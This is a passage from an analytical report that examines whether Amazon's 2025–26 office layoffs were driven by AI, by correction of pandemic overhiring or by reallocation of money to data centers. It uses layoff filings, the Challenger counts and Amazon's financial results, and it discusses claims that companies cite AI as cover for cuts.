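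Anticipation and reallocation fit better, since both leave the remaining employees to do the work of those who left. The engineer's account is especially close to anticipation, because her managers doubled the output they expected based on what they thought AI could do. Most of the workload reports, though, could fit either one.

A few employees do say that AI took their jobs. One woman who had spent around 11 years at Amazon wrote on LinkedIn that the company had laid her off for the second time. India TV's *AI took my job* (2026) reports that she had spent years making her team's systems run more smoothly, and that AI then automated what she had built. But India TV did not name her, and it paraphrased the part about automation. If her account is accurate, AI directly replaced her work, but this would not contradict Amazon's denial, which covered only the "vast majority" of the cuts.

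## Layoff filings and counts by stated reason

WARN notices cover far more people than one employee's story, and in Washington, Amazon's home state, they list the job titles of the employees being laid off. Amazon filed its Washington notice for the January cuts on 30 January 2026, two days after Galetti's memo, according to Dailyfly's *Nearly 2,200 Seattle-area jobs included in latest round of Amazon corporate layoffs*. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported that the notice covered 2,198 people, more than half of them in core product and engineering organizations.

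The Washington notice for the October round covered 2,303 people. The two notices add up to 4,501 people, or 15% of the 30,000 office jobs Amazon cut worldwide. They leave out about 400 Washington employees who lost their jobs when the Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh stores closed, according to Washington Retail's *Amazon workforce reductions affect Washington state and Seattle tech sector*. The people covered by the notices are a large sample but probably not a typical one, since a headquarters tends to have more engineers and executives than other offices.

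### Who lost their jobs in Washington State

Software developers were the largest group in both notices. In October there were more than 600 of them, over a quarter of the total, according to Asianet Newsable, an Indian news site. Amazon also cut more than 500 management roles, about 22%, along with staff in recruiting, human resources, marketing, advertising and legal.

CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Software Developers, Engineers, Directors And Managers In Washington* counted "hundreds" of developers at levels I, II and III (entry level to senior) in the January layoffs. Product and project managers and other engineers came next. The list also included applied scientists, research scientists, economists, designers, sales staff, dozens of administrative and HR assistants, and directors of finance, software development, research science and design.

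Asianet Newsable took the number of developers laid off as a sign that AI tools were changing software jobs. Developers are an AI-exposed occupation, and Amazon had given them Kiro six months before the January cuts. But a technology company employs many developers, so even random layoffs would hit many of them. The notices don't show whether developers' share of the cuts was larger than their share of the staff, because they list only the people leaving. If developers made up 15% of Amazon's office staff in Washington, they lost their jobs in October at about 1.7 times the average rate, which would support the claim that AI was replacing them. If they made up 40%, they lost their jobs at about two-thirds of the average rate, which would mean Amazon was protecting them.

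The job titles also fit poorly with Amazon's explanation. Most developers at levels I to III supervise nobody, so cutting 600 of them doesn't remove a layer of management. The count of managers includes product, project and program managers, who at technology companies usually coordinate work without having direct reports. CRN also counted customer success managers and risk managers under "managing roles". Amazon did cut some supervisors, including software development managers and directors, but the lists suggest that removing layers was only part of what it was doing.

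One would expect a mix this broad if Amazon had told most teams to shrink and let them choose whom to cut. That could happen under correction (in the sense of undoing overhiring), reallocation or anticipation. The applied scientists in the mix are weak evidence against reallocation, because Amazon often gives that title to machine-learning specialists, though some of them may have worked on projects the company no longer wanted.

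Amazon's October letter to Washington bears on Plumb's theory about foreign labor. The company said the cuts were permanent and had nothing to do with relocating or outsourcing operations, according to Asianet Newsable. If that is true, Amazon was not sending the work abroad or to contractors, though it could still have given some of it to visa holders already on its staff.

### New York's question about automation

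New York was the first state to ask employers about AI on its layoff form. In January 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul told the state's labor department to collect more information from employers that file WARN notices, and the department added a checkbox that March. Employers are supposed to tick it if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs and then name the technology, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026).

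In nearly a year, 162 employers sent New York State more than 750 notices covering almost 28,300 workers, and none of them gave AI as a reason, according to GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*. The employers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which had all talked publicly about adopting AI tools, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs*.

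No notice had cited AI as of May 2026, according to National Law Review. Giella (2026) reported the same on 3 December in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*. However, she was describing "the year since New York made the change", which had happened 21 months earlier, so she may have been repeating the spring count.

Amazon's blank checkbox is consistent with its public denial. A "no" on the form would be a stronger denial, because New York asks whether technology contributed at all, while Amazon told the Associated Press only that AI was not the reason for the "vast majority" of the cuts. If a manager laid off two analysts because an AI tool could draft their reports, those layoffs should count on the form. But a blank box could also mean that nobody considered the question, and Amazon's answer applies only to its New York employees. The count also ends around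 January 2026, so Amazon may have been reporting its October cuts.

New York's total of zero is hard to believe. US employers publicly gave AI as the reason for 4.5% of the job cuts they announced in 2025, and the same share of the state's 28,300 affected workers would be about 1,300. The companies that cited AI may have made few cuts in New York, but some employers probably left the box blank when they should have ticked it.

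National Law Review suggests several reasons. The state legislature did not amend the WARN Act when the department added the question, so employers may doubt they have to answer it. They may also be unsure what "technological innovation or automation" covers, or whether AI has to be the only cause. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted by Giella, said that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

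Incentives probably matter too. A company that tells investors AI has made employees unnecessary may see its share price rise. It gains nothing by telling a labor department the same thing, and may attract questions from unions, reporters and legislators. The form can therefore help catch one kind of AI-washing. If a company credits AI to investors but leaves the box blank for the same layoff, the discrepancy needs explaining. Amazon gave investors and the state much the same answer.

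The form also misses layoffs too small to require a notice. An employer with at least 50 full-time staff in New York must file if it closes a site and 25 or more people lose their jobs, according to *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025). If the site stays open, the employer must file when it lays off 250 people within 30 days, or 25 if they make up a third of the staff there. If Amazon cut 8.6% of the staff at an open office of 2,500 people, the rate at which it cut its corporate workforce over the two rounds, 215 people would lose their jobs and Amazon would not have to tell the state.

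Replacement by AI may be easiest to see in small layoffs. In 2026 the New York State Nurses Association accused Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx of replacing 12 nurses with AI (TechSpot, *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI*, 2026). If the union is right, this was a clear case of replacement, but the layoff was too small to require a notice. Employers also don't have to file when they leave a vacancy unfilled because software now does the work.

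### Bills that would require fuller reporting

New York's legislature tried to fill some of these gaps in June 2026, when it passed the AI Labor Information Act. Businesses with more than 50 employees would have to report annually, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026), as would publicly traded companies. They would tell the state how many employees AI had displaced, how many hours it had cut, how many jobs it had created and how many positions they had left unfilled because of it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). In early September, lawmakers were still pressing Hochul to act on the bill, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026).

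A second New York proposal, the Automation Displacement Protection Act, would produce better evidence. Employers would have to describe the tasks they were automating and name the supplier of the AI system, so outsiders could check whether the system could do those tasks. The bill covers job losses caused "in whole or in substantial part" by AI or other automation, so AI would not have to be the only cause. It would also give affected workers a 90-day transition period with pay or retraining, and fine employers up to $10,000 a day for willful violations, according to National Law Review. Those costs would give employers a strong reason to attribute layoffs to something else.

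On 30 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 951, which requires employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff. The law does not change the size thresholds, the 60-day notice period or the penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), so it will still not cover small layoffs. It takes effect in July 2027, and the state will then publish a summary every quarter. Giella reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 also ties WARN notices to AI.

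Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025, and three House members introduced their own version in June 2026. The act would require companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the results.

Even with all of these in force, the states and the Labor Department would still rely on employers to decide what caused a layoff. Some of the definitions are also narrow. New York's displacement bill, for example, covers jobs lost to "the introduction or expanded use" of an AI system. A company that cut 1,000 jobs to pay for data centers could truthfully report none of them, and a company that cut jobs before its AI tools were ready would have a good argument for leaving them out.

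### How the Challenger report sorts job cuts

The best-known count of reasons for layoffs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago outplacement firm, which employers pay to help departing staff find new work. In its monthly Challenger report, the firm adds up the job cuts that US-based employers announce and sorts them by reason. It relies on the reasons employers give in their announcements and does not independently measure what caused each cut, as Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports.

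Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Surge in January; Highest January Total Since 2009* (2026) lists job cuts under 28 categories. The January figures add up to 108,435, the total number of cuts that month, so the firm counts each job under only one reason, even when a layoff has several causes. If a company overhired, wants money for chips and expects AI to help, its layoffs could reasonably go under "Restructuring", "Cost-Cutting" or "Artificial Intelligence", but the count would leave out the other two causes.

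The firm's categories also don't clearly separate AI-related job cuts from others. Besides "Artificial Intelligence", which it has tracked since 2023, the firm has a category called "Technological Update (possibly AI)". That category held 20,219 job cuts in 2025, compared with 54,836 under "Artificial Intelligence". Counting both would raise AI's share of that year's cuts from 4.5% to 6.2%.

### Where Amazon's cuts went in the count

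In January 2026 the firm counted 7,624 job cuts under AI, or 7% of the total. Amazon announced 16,000 cuts, so the firm must have counted most of them under other reasons. The AI count probably included far fewer than 7,624 Amazon cuts, because Dow also announced 4,500 cuts that month and cited AI and automation. If the firm counted all of Dow's cuts under AI, only 3,124 remain for all other employers, including Amazon.

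The report does not give Amazon's category, but the sizes rule out most of them. These were the five largest:

| Reason | Job cuts in January 2026 | Could it hold all 16,000 of Amazon's? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract Loss | 30,784 | No, if it holds the 30,000 cuts UPS announced after ending its work for Amazon |
| Market and Economic Conditions | 28,392 | Yes |
| Restructuring | 20,044 | Yes |
| Closing | 12,738 | No |
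| Artificial Intelligence | 7,624 | No |

Restructuring is the more likely of the two remaining categories, since the firm wrote that Amazon had cut the jobs "as it restructures its layers of management". If the firm did use that category, Amazon's cuts made up about 80% of it. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, noted Jassy's forecast that AI would lead to job losses, but thought these cuts were "due more to over hiring and reducing layers than to the new technology". He is an informed outsider who favors correction as the explanation, but he gave no evidence beyond what Amazon had said.

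The report can also mislead readers about where jobs were cut. It shows 19,526 cuts in Washington State in January, but Amazon's notice to the state covered 2,198 people. The firm lists cuts either where they happen or at the employer's headquarters, so it almost certainly assigned all of Amazon's worldwide cuts to Washington.

Amazon's 14,000 job cuts in October 2025 are harder to match to a stated reason. Employers cited cost-cutting for 50,437 job cuts that month and AI for 31,039, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *October Challenger Report* (2025). Market and economic conditions came third with 21,104, as Entrepreneur's *AI and Cost-Cutting Lead to the Worst October Layoffs in 22 Years* reported. Each total is large enough to include Amazon's cuts. Challenger may have counted them under AI because of Galetti's October memo, or under another reason because of Jassy's denial two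 days later.

If the firm counted Amazon's October cuts under AI, they made up 45% of that month's AI figure and about a quarter of the full-year 2025 figure. The firm may also have put two halves of one reorganization under different reasons only because Galetti wrote about AI in one memo and not in the other.

### The AI count since January

Employers have cited AI far more often since then. By the end of November 2026, they had given it as the reason for 142,393 job cuts that year, 21% of the total, compared with 54,694 in the same months of 2025, according to Giella. Blumenfeld (2026) wrote in the firm's *Challenger Report* that employers announced 692,510 cuts overall in the first eleven months, down 41% from the year before.

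The increase was uneven. Employers had already cited AI for 112,713 cuts by the end of July, Human Resources Director reported. In November they cited it for 20,992, or 28% of that month's cuts and more than 16 times the October figure, according to the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). That leaves fewer than 8,700 for August, September and October combined. The swings probably reflect when a few large employers happened to announce their plans, since AI's capabilities did not collapse in August and recover in November.

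In November, Procter & Gamble, which is based in Ohio, said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and CFi.CN reported that it planned to do so through automation. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month and Ohio had 15,790, both far above the year before. If Challenger counted Procter & Gamble's plan under AI, the plan could account for most of the month's AI figure. Many of those jobs would still exist for years, and the plan depends on automation working as the company expects, but Challenger counts them the same way as jobs that software has already taken over.

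A count like this can't detect AI-washing, because the firm relies on the reason each employer gives. If one company replaces 1,000 workers with software and another lays off 1,000 because it hired too many people in 2021, but both credit AI, each adds 1,000 to the AI figure. The rise during 2026 could therefore mean that AI was replacing more workers, or that more companies found it convenient to cite AI. Andy Challenger raised the second possibility in February, when he said that the market "appears to be rewarding companies that mention it".

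The Challenger report's AI figure could be too high or too low. David Sacks, whom Semafor's *US layoffs in January hit highest monthly record since 2009* (2026) called the White House tech czar, thought January's 7% was probably too high because employers had reported it themselves. He would be right if most errors came from companies exaggerating AI's role. But New York's empty checkboxes suggest that employers also keep quiet about AI in some settings, and the Challenger report would miss those cases. This uncertainty limits what the figures can prove, including for Oxford Economics, a consultancy that has used them to argue that AI explains few layoffs. Official labor statistics avoid the problem because they measure employment without asking companies about their motives.

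The count adds little to what Amazon had already said. The firm that compiles the count most likely put the January cuts under restructuring because Galetti had written about layers and bureaucracy. If she had repeated her October remarks about AI, the same 16,000 layoffs could have tripled the number attributed to AI that month.

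## Amazon's hiring and spending

Amazon publishes its headcount and spending every quarter. These figures help test two of the explanations for the January layoffs, though they can't show managers' motives. If the layoffs were a correction, Amazon should have had more office staff than it needed in late 2025. If they were a reallocation, data center costs should already have been putting pressure on the rest of the budget by then.

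### Headcount since 2019

Amazon had 798,000 employees at the end of 2019, according to its annual reports. It had about 1.3 million a year later and 1.6 million at the end of 2021, after the pandemic pushed shoppers online. The total fell to 1.54 million in 2022 and has changed little since. In its fourth-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported 1,576,000 employees at the end of 2025.

This doubling, which people often cite as proof that Amazon overhired, is a poor measure of overhiring in its offices because most Amazon employees work in warehouses. The company added about 743,000 people between the end of 2019 and the end of 2022, while its corporate workforce in early 2023 was about 350,000. Even if Amazon had employed no office staff in 2019, more than half of the growth would have come from outside its offices.

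The total also fluctuates too much to show the effect of the layoffs. It rose by 32,000 between June and September 2025, more than the number of office jobs Amazon cut in October and January combined. Between the end of September 2025 and the end of March 2026, a period that includes both announcements, it fell by only 3,000.

Amazon doesn't publish a yearly count of its office staff, which would be far more useful. The only firm number is 350,000, and there is no comparable public figure for 2019. Fortune (2025) reported that the 27,000 jobs cut in 2022–23 were a "high-single-digit percentage" of Amazon's office jobs. If that means 7% to 9%, the company had between 300,000 and 386,000 office employees before those cuts. This rough estimate is consistent with the 350,000 figure but doesn't show how quickly Amazon's office staff grew to that size.

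The case that Amazon overhired in its offices therefore depends mostly on what people there have said. Jassy blamed rapid hiring for the 2023 cuts, and he told The Information at Davos in January 2026 that pandemic overhiring had left too many layers of bureaucracy, according to OPB. Matt McClain, who joined Amazon in 2020 to help forecast how many employees it would need, gave OPB a slightly different account. "We hired what we needed at the time", he said, but the company needed fewer people, especially recruiters, once growth slowed. If he is right, Amazon could have had too many office workers without anyone having made a mistake.

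### Whether pandemic hiring can still explain cuts in 2026

Amazon's hiring surge was over by 2022, and the company had since cut 27,000 office jobs to undo it. Sales rose 11% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, so by the time of the January cuts Amazon was selling about a quarter more than in 2023. If it still had 10% too many office employees at the end of 2023, and its need for staff then grew at least half as fast as sales, the surplus would have disappeared by the end of 2025 without further cuts.

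Correction can explain the January cuts only if something else is also true. Amazon may have hired heavily again after 2023, which outsiders can't check without a yearly count. The earlier cuts may have been much too small. Or Amazon may have decided that an office needs fewer people, so a team it considered well staffed in 2023 looked overstaffed in 2025.

Some evidence suggests that the earlier cuts did not remove all the excess staff. McClain kept his job through 2022 and 2023 and lost it in October 2025, although demand for recruiting had dropped long before. Fortune reported that Amazon's human resources division, which includes the recruiters, still had more than 10,000 employees that month. The division had been among the units Amazon cut most heavily in 2023.

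The lower standard is just as plausible, and it makes correction much harder to separate from the other explanations. Executives may decide a company should be leaner because they want the money for something else or expect software to make up the difference. McClain thought AI put this kind of pressure on Amazon, through what he called "an expectation to be more efficient by using AI". If he is right, pandemic hiring explains why Amazon had jobs to cut but not why it cut them in 2026.

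### Jassy's campaign against management layers

Amazon can make a better case that it had too many managers, because Jassy was complaining about them well before the layoffs. In a September 2024 memo, he asked each senior executive's organization to raise its ratio of individual contributors (employees who manage nobody) to managers by at least 15% by the end of March 2025. He also complained about meetings held to prepare for other meetings, and at Davos in January 2026 he was still complaining about "the pre-meeting for the pre-meeting for the meeting". He said employees had stopped bringing recommendations because they knew the decision would be made three meetings later.

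Amazon's target of a 15% increase in the ratio of individual contributors to managers did not require layoffs. An organization with 700 contributors and 100 managers, a ratio of 7 to 1, would need to reach 8.05 to 1. It could do so by dismissing 14 managers, or by making 12 of them individual contributors, which would leave 712 contributors and 88 managers. The second option would save Amazon little money.

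The deadline also passed seven months before the October cuts. Amazon has not published the ratio, so outsiders can't tell whether it missed the target or met it and decided to go further.

The layoff notices described earlier could show whether managers left faster than everyone else. Management roles made up about 22% of Amazon's October cuts in Washington State. In the seven-to-one organization, managers would be 12.5% of the staff, so a cut with that mix would quickly raise the ratio of individual contributors to managers. But the 22% includes product and project managers, and those with no direct reports would have counted as individual contributors under Jassy's target.

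Jassy probably meant what he said about management layers, since he had campaigned against them for a long time. That campaign explains some of the cuts, but it doesn't explain well why hundreds of software developers lost their jobs at the same time.

### How much Amazon was spending

Amazon's capital expenditure was rising much faster than its sales. The table compares this spending with operating income, which is profit before interest and tax, and free cash flow, which Amazon defines as cash from operations minus net purchases of property and equipment.

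| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | 12 months to June 2026 | 12 months to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating income | 68.6 | 80.0 | 93.7 | 104.4 |
| Cash from operations | 115.9 | 139.5 | 161.4 | 168.3 |
| Capital expenditure, net | 77.7 | 128.3 | 169.0 | 210.7 |
| Free cash flow | 38.2 | 11.2 | −7.6 | −42.4 |

The 2024 and 2025 figures come from Amazon's fourth-quarter results, and the June figures come from its second-quarter release (Amazon, 2026). The last column is derived from the third-quarter results, published on 29 October (Amazon, 2026). In each release, Amazon attributed the rise in capital expenditure mainly to AI.

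By these measures Amazon was not in financial trouble. Its operating margin of 13.9% in the third quarter of 2026 was the highest it had ever reported. But it was spending cash as fast as it came in, and by mid-2026 it was spending more than it took in.

The timing fits reallocation well. Amazon's twelve-month free cash flow fell from $47.7 billion in September 2024 to $14.8 billion in September 2025, a month before the first round of cuts. Eight days after Galetti's January memo, Amazon told investors it expected to invest about $200 billion in 2026, 56% more than in 2025. In July it raised the plan to $220 billion, an increase Jassy attributed mainly to higher memory chip prices (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*).

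*Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Jassy kept Amazon's 2026 spending plan at $220 billion in October. The sum covers robots and satellites as well as AI. Amazon had already spent about $172 billion by the end of September. To stay within the plan, it would have to spend over a third less in the fourth quarter than the $75.9 billion it spent in the third. It expects capital expenditure to rise significantly again in 2027, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese financial news site's account of the October earnings call.

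### What 30,000 jobs are worth

Amazon has not said how much the cuts save. If each job cost the company between $200,000 and $300,000 a year in salary, bonus, stock, benefits and office space, the 30,000 jobs cost roughly $6 billion to $9 billion a year.

The range is an assumption and may be too high. It looks reasonable for Seattle, where Amazon's visa forms showed a median wage of $142,800, excluding stock and benefits. But the cuts were worldwide, and thousands were expected in India, where office salaries are much lower. Amazon also spends no cash when it pays employees in new shares, so the cuts would reduce its cash spending by less than its reported expenses.

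| Compared with | Amount | One year's payroll savings as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Planned capital expenditure for 2026 | $220 billion | 3–4% |
| Increase in capital expenditure over 2025 | $92 billion | 7–10% |
| Amount added to the 2026 plan in July | $20 billion | 30–45% |
| Operating income in 2025 | $80 billion | 8–11% |
| Free cash flow in 2025 | $11.2 billion | 54–80% |

A full year of savings from cutting 30,000 jobs would cover seven to eleven days of Amazon's capital expenditure at its third-quarter 2026 rate. The July increase alone, which Jassy attributed mainly to memory prices, was more than twice the highest estimate of those savings.

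Savings from the layoffs covered little of the cost of the data centers. Most of the money came from Amazon's operations, and the company borrowed much of the rest. It raised $67 billion in long-term debt in the first half of 2026, at least seven times the annual payroll savings, and had begun the year with $123 billion in cash and securities.

Data center spending may still have contributed to the cuts. The $6 billion in savings is small compared with capital expenditure but large compared with the cash left over in 2025, and it would matter to a finance chief who saw free cash flow falling toward zero. Companies also don't usually match each saving to a particular purchase. Executives might tell every division to hold down its costs because the company is spending heavily elsewhere, and a manager in advertising would then cut four jobs without knowing what a data center costs.

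Depreciation makes this kind of pressure more likely. When Amazon buys a server, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the machine, so heavy spending keeps reducing profits long after the cash is spent. Amazon's charge for depreciation and similar costs rose by $13 billion, from $52.8 billion in 2024 to $65.8 billion in 2025. Savings of $6 billion to $9 billion would offset about half to two-thirds of that increase, but a far smaller share of the spending on data centers. Amazon has never said that it cut jobs to offset depreciation, but an executive who wanted to protect the profit margin would have had good reason to.

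### The cost of severance

Amazon took a $1.8 billion severance charge in the third quarter of 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Reports Strong Q3 Amid AI and Cloud Expansion*. Amazon (2025) attributed such costs primarily to "planned role eliminations". It added another $730 million in the fourth quarter. If the two charges cover only the 30,000 jobs, they come to about $84,000 per job, and Amazon would recover the money through savings within three to five months after the employees left.

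Companies record severance once they consider it probable and can estimate it, so the third-quarter charge suggests that Amazon's plans were well advanced by 30 September, four weeks before Galetti announced the October cuts. If each charge covered only its own round, the first would be about $129,000 for each of the 14,000 October jobs, and the second only $46,000 for each of the 16,000 January jobs. Differences in seniority or location could explain some of that gap, but the first charge may also have covered part of the January round. That would support the view that the two rounds were one program, planned before Kiro had been on the market for three months.

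### Whether the cuts were "financially driven"

The experts OPB cited thought Amazon was cutting jobs to free up money for data centers. Andy Challenger told OPB that companies like Amazon were under "a lot of pressure" to make cuts because of their investments. Two weeks before the October announcement, Fortune reported that Amazon was looking for ways to lower employee costs while investing aggressively in AI.

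None of them disclosed any inside knowledge of Amazon's budget. The pressure Challenger described is compatible with his view that Amazon had overhired, since a company that needs to save money will look for savings where it has too many employees.

Jassy told investors on 30 October 2025 that the cuts were "not really financially driven". On the same call, Amazon's management said it expected capital expenditure of about $125 billion in 2025 and more in 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). These spending plans gave Jassy a reason not to describe the layoffs as a way to free up cash.

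Still, the accounts partly support Jassy. Amazon did not need layoffs to pay for data centers, because lenders were willing to provide far more than the layoffs could save. In October 2026, 鲍 reports, Jassy said the company could afford its AI plans, and Amazon's borrowing by then supported that claim.

Money may still have played a part. In Galetti's October memo, Amazon said it would be "reducing in some areas and hiring in others", with an overall reduction of 14,000 jobs. If 14,000 is the net figure after new hires, Amazon eliminated more jobs than that and moved some of its payroll to work it considered more important. That would be a financial decision even if the company had plenty of money.

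### Hiring since the cuts

Amazon had 1,575,000 employees at the end of March 2026 and 1,595,000 at the end of June, 17,000 more than in September 2025, before the layoffs. Most of the US employees whose positions were cut had 90 days to look for another job inside the company, so June was the first quarter-end by which nearly all of the 30,000 people affected should have left or moved. If they all left, Amazon must have added about 47,000 people elsewhere.

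Many of those were probably warehouse workers, since deliveries were growing quickly, and their numbers have no bearing on whether Amazon had too many people in its offices. Neither do the 300,000 seasonal workers Amazon planned to hire in the United States for the 2026 holidays, up from 250,000 the year before. The headcount figures exclude temporary staff.

Stock pay gives a better picture of Amazon's office workforce, because the company gives shares mainly to salaried employees and reports the cost by type of work. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, that cost fell 30% in sales and marketing and 4% in general and administrative functions, such as finance and law. It rose 1% in technology and infrastructure. Amazon's total sales grew 20% over the same period.

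Amazon thus seems to have shifted pay away from selling and toward technology, as one would expect if it were reallocating resources. The evidence is only suggestive, because stock costs also depend on the share price when Amazon grants the awards and on how much it pays in cash instead. Total stock pay had already fallen in 2025, from $22.0 billion to $19.5 billion, even though most of the people Amazon was laying off were still on the payroll for nearly all of that year.

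Amazon kept hiring for some kinds of work. In October, GeekWire (2025) reported that Galetti expected further cuts in 2026 alongside hiring in key strategic areas. By July, Amazon had announced a $1 billion investment in a team of AI engineers who would work inside customers' businesses, and it was taking on the interns and junior staff whom Garman had praised. The investment in a new team suggests that Amazon was not only trying to shrink.

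However, the January cuts included jobs in Amazon's artificial general intelligence unit as well as in retail and devices, according to Human Resources Director, and Amazon cut the unit again in July. Millward reported that David Luan, who had run its AGI Lab, had left in recent months. Amazon was spending most of its AI money on chips and buildings whose capacity it could rent out, and its own model builders had to compete for the rest. By October 2026 its cloud service was selling access to the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could profit from AI without building the best models itself.

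Judging by the accounts, reallocation explains the timing of Amazon's cuts better than correction does. The pandemic hiring surge was four years old by January 2026, and sales had grown enough to absorb much of the surplus staff. The squeeze on cash began in the year before the cuts and has continued since. Correction remains the better explanation for the cuts to managers, whose numbers Jassy had been trying to reduce since 2024. The figures are also consistent with anticipation, because a company that expected AI to do more of its office work would also have spent heavily on chips and trimmed its payroll.

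## The argument that companies use AI as cover

Amazon's accounts show why the company might have wanted a smaller payroll, but not why so many people expected it to misstate the reason. That expectation came from a general argument about corporate incentives, which several economists and analysts made in January and February 2026. Put together, their remarks amount to this:

1. Many companies hired too many people during the pandemic, or are now under pressure to cut costs.
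2. Admitting either one looks bad, because it suggests poor management or a weak business.
3. Crediting AI makes the same cuts look modern, and executives expect investors to like it.
4. Companies therefore credit AI for some cuts they would have made anyway, so their stated reasons exaggerate AI's role.

The conclusion is about companies in general, so it can't show what any one company did. It could be true even if some employers did replace people with software.

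### What the skeptics based it on

Oxford Economics made nearly the whole argument in a briefing on 7 January. The consultancy suspected some firms of trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story", according to *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (Lichtenberg, 2026). It thought that blaming AI "conveys a more positive message to investors" than admitting to weak demand or past overhiring. The figures in the briefing are not evidence of the firms' motives.

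According to the Challenger report, which relies on the reasons employers give, employers cited AI for nearly 55,000 US job cuts in the first 11 months of 2025, or 4.5% of the total. They cited market and economic conditions for 245,000. Oxford Economics noted that 1.5 to 1.8 million Americans lose their jobs each month. The cuts attributed to AI average about 5,000 a month, or about 0.3% of those losses.

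Employers attributed only a small share of the cuts to AI, but the figures do not show whether that explanation was false. They do somewhat weaken the argument that companies cite AI to avoid admitting that business is weak, because employers blamed market conditions for more than four times as many cuts as they blamed on AI. Even if every AI cut was mislabeled, AI-washing would have affected fewer than one in twenty of the cuts announced in that period. The possible scale is larger now that employers cite AI for about a fifth of announced cuts.

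A comparison with tariffs gives the skeptics better support. Employers blamed tariffs for fewer than 8,000 job cuts in 2025, and economists who spoke to the Guardian found it hard to believe that AI had eliminated so many more jobs, according to HCAMag's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts*. Some employers may have avoided mentioning tariffs for political reasons, but that doesn't show that they cited AI instead, since they could choose from more than two dozen other reasons.

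Oxford Economics also proposed a test in *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026). If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, productivity growth should be speeding up, because each remaining worker would be producing more. In most places it wasn't, though the firm allowed that this "could change quickly" if AI kept improving and many companies adopted it. The test can help rebut claims of mass replacement, but it is far too coarse to detect AI-washing. Even if software had fully replaced all 55,000 people whose jobs employers said they cut because of AI, that would be about 0.03% of the roughly 160 million workers in the United States, too few to show up in national productivity figures.

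The briefing also described how AI could cause layoffs without replacing anyone. Companies that want to experiment with AI may have to cut other budgets, including wages, to pay for it, as ITPro's *Businesses aren't laying off staff because of AI* reports. Under this reallocation explanation, a company that attributed such cuts to AI would be telling the truth.

In *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030*, the research firm Forrester described weekly conversations with clients whose chief executives had told them to lay off a fifth of the staff and replace them with AI. When Forrester asked whether they had a mature AI application ready to do the work, nine times out of ten the clients said no and had not started on one. Forrester concluded that most of the layoffs were "financially driven".

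Forrester's account is closer to direct observation than anything in the Oxford Economics briefing, but Forrester did not say how many clients it had counted. Those clients were also asking how to replace people with AI, and a company that already had working software would have less need to ask. The answer also doesn't show why the chief executive wanted the cuts, because staff would give the same "no" to one who honestly expected the software to be ready in a year and to one who was using AI as an excuse.

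Forrester sells advice on this subject, and the post ends by inviting readers to book a guidance session. The firm stands to gain from the post's message that companies are getting AI wrong but can't ignore it, though the message may still be true. Forrester also takes the technology seriously, forecasting that AI and automation will eliminate 10.4 million US jobs by 2030, or 6.1% of the total.

Forrester's *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate* also predicts that companies will quietly reverse more than half of the layoffs they attribute to AI. By June 2026, some studies had found that about a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted the decision, according to TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect*. The prediction remains unproven, because these studies counted companies rather than layoffs and included some companies that had only expressed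 regret. Even widespread rehiring wouldn't show that companies had used AI as cover, since they could have honestly misjudged what AI could do.

Two other researchers focused on what executives want to tell investors. Molly Kinder, who studies AI and work at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said that cutting jobs in anticipation of AI lets executives present themselves as "cutting-edge" and good at finding savings. She called this a "very investor-friendly message", much more so than admitting that "the business is ailing", according to the Oman Observer reprint. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, thought AI had become a convenient excuse for companies that had coped badly with tariffs, falling immigration and uncertain policy. She told Rogelberg that no chief executive would admit to shareholders that he had "totally mismanaged the macroeconomic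 situation".

Kinder had worked on a Yale Budget Lab study that found AI had little effect on the job market as a whole. The study gives them both good reason to doubt that AI was replacing workers on a large scale, but it didn't examine how executives choose their explanations for layoffs, so both were making informed guesses on that point.

Cappelli, the Wharton professor, told Lichtenberg about research on "phantom layoffs", which companies announced to raise their share prices but never carried out. Share prices used to rise on news of job cuts, but the tactic stopped working a few decades ago, when investors noticed that the layoffs weren't happening. This precedent makes it easy to believe that some companies would invent a reason for real layoffs.

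Karan Girotra, a professor of management at Cornell University, also doubted that AI was replacing the workers. He told the Associated Press that most of the gains from AI go to individual employees, who "get their work done earlier", according to Carrier Management. If ten analysts each save four hours in a 40-hour week, they free up the equivalent of one full-time job, but the company saves no money until a manager divides one analyst's work among the other nine. Girotra thought companies need time to reorganize like this. He cited no data, and his argument is about how quickly AI can reduce a workforce rather than whether executives are honest.

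### Whether investors reward companies for citing AI

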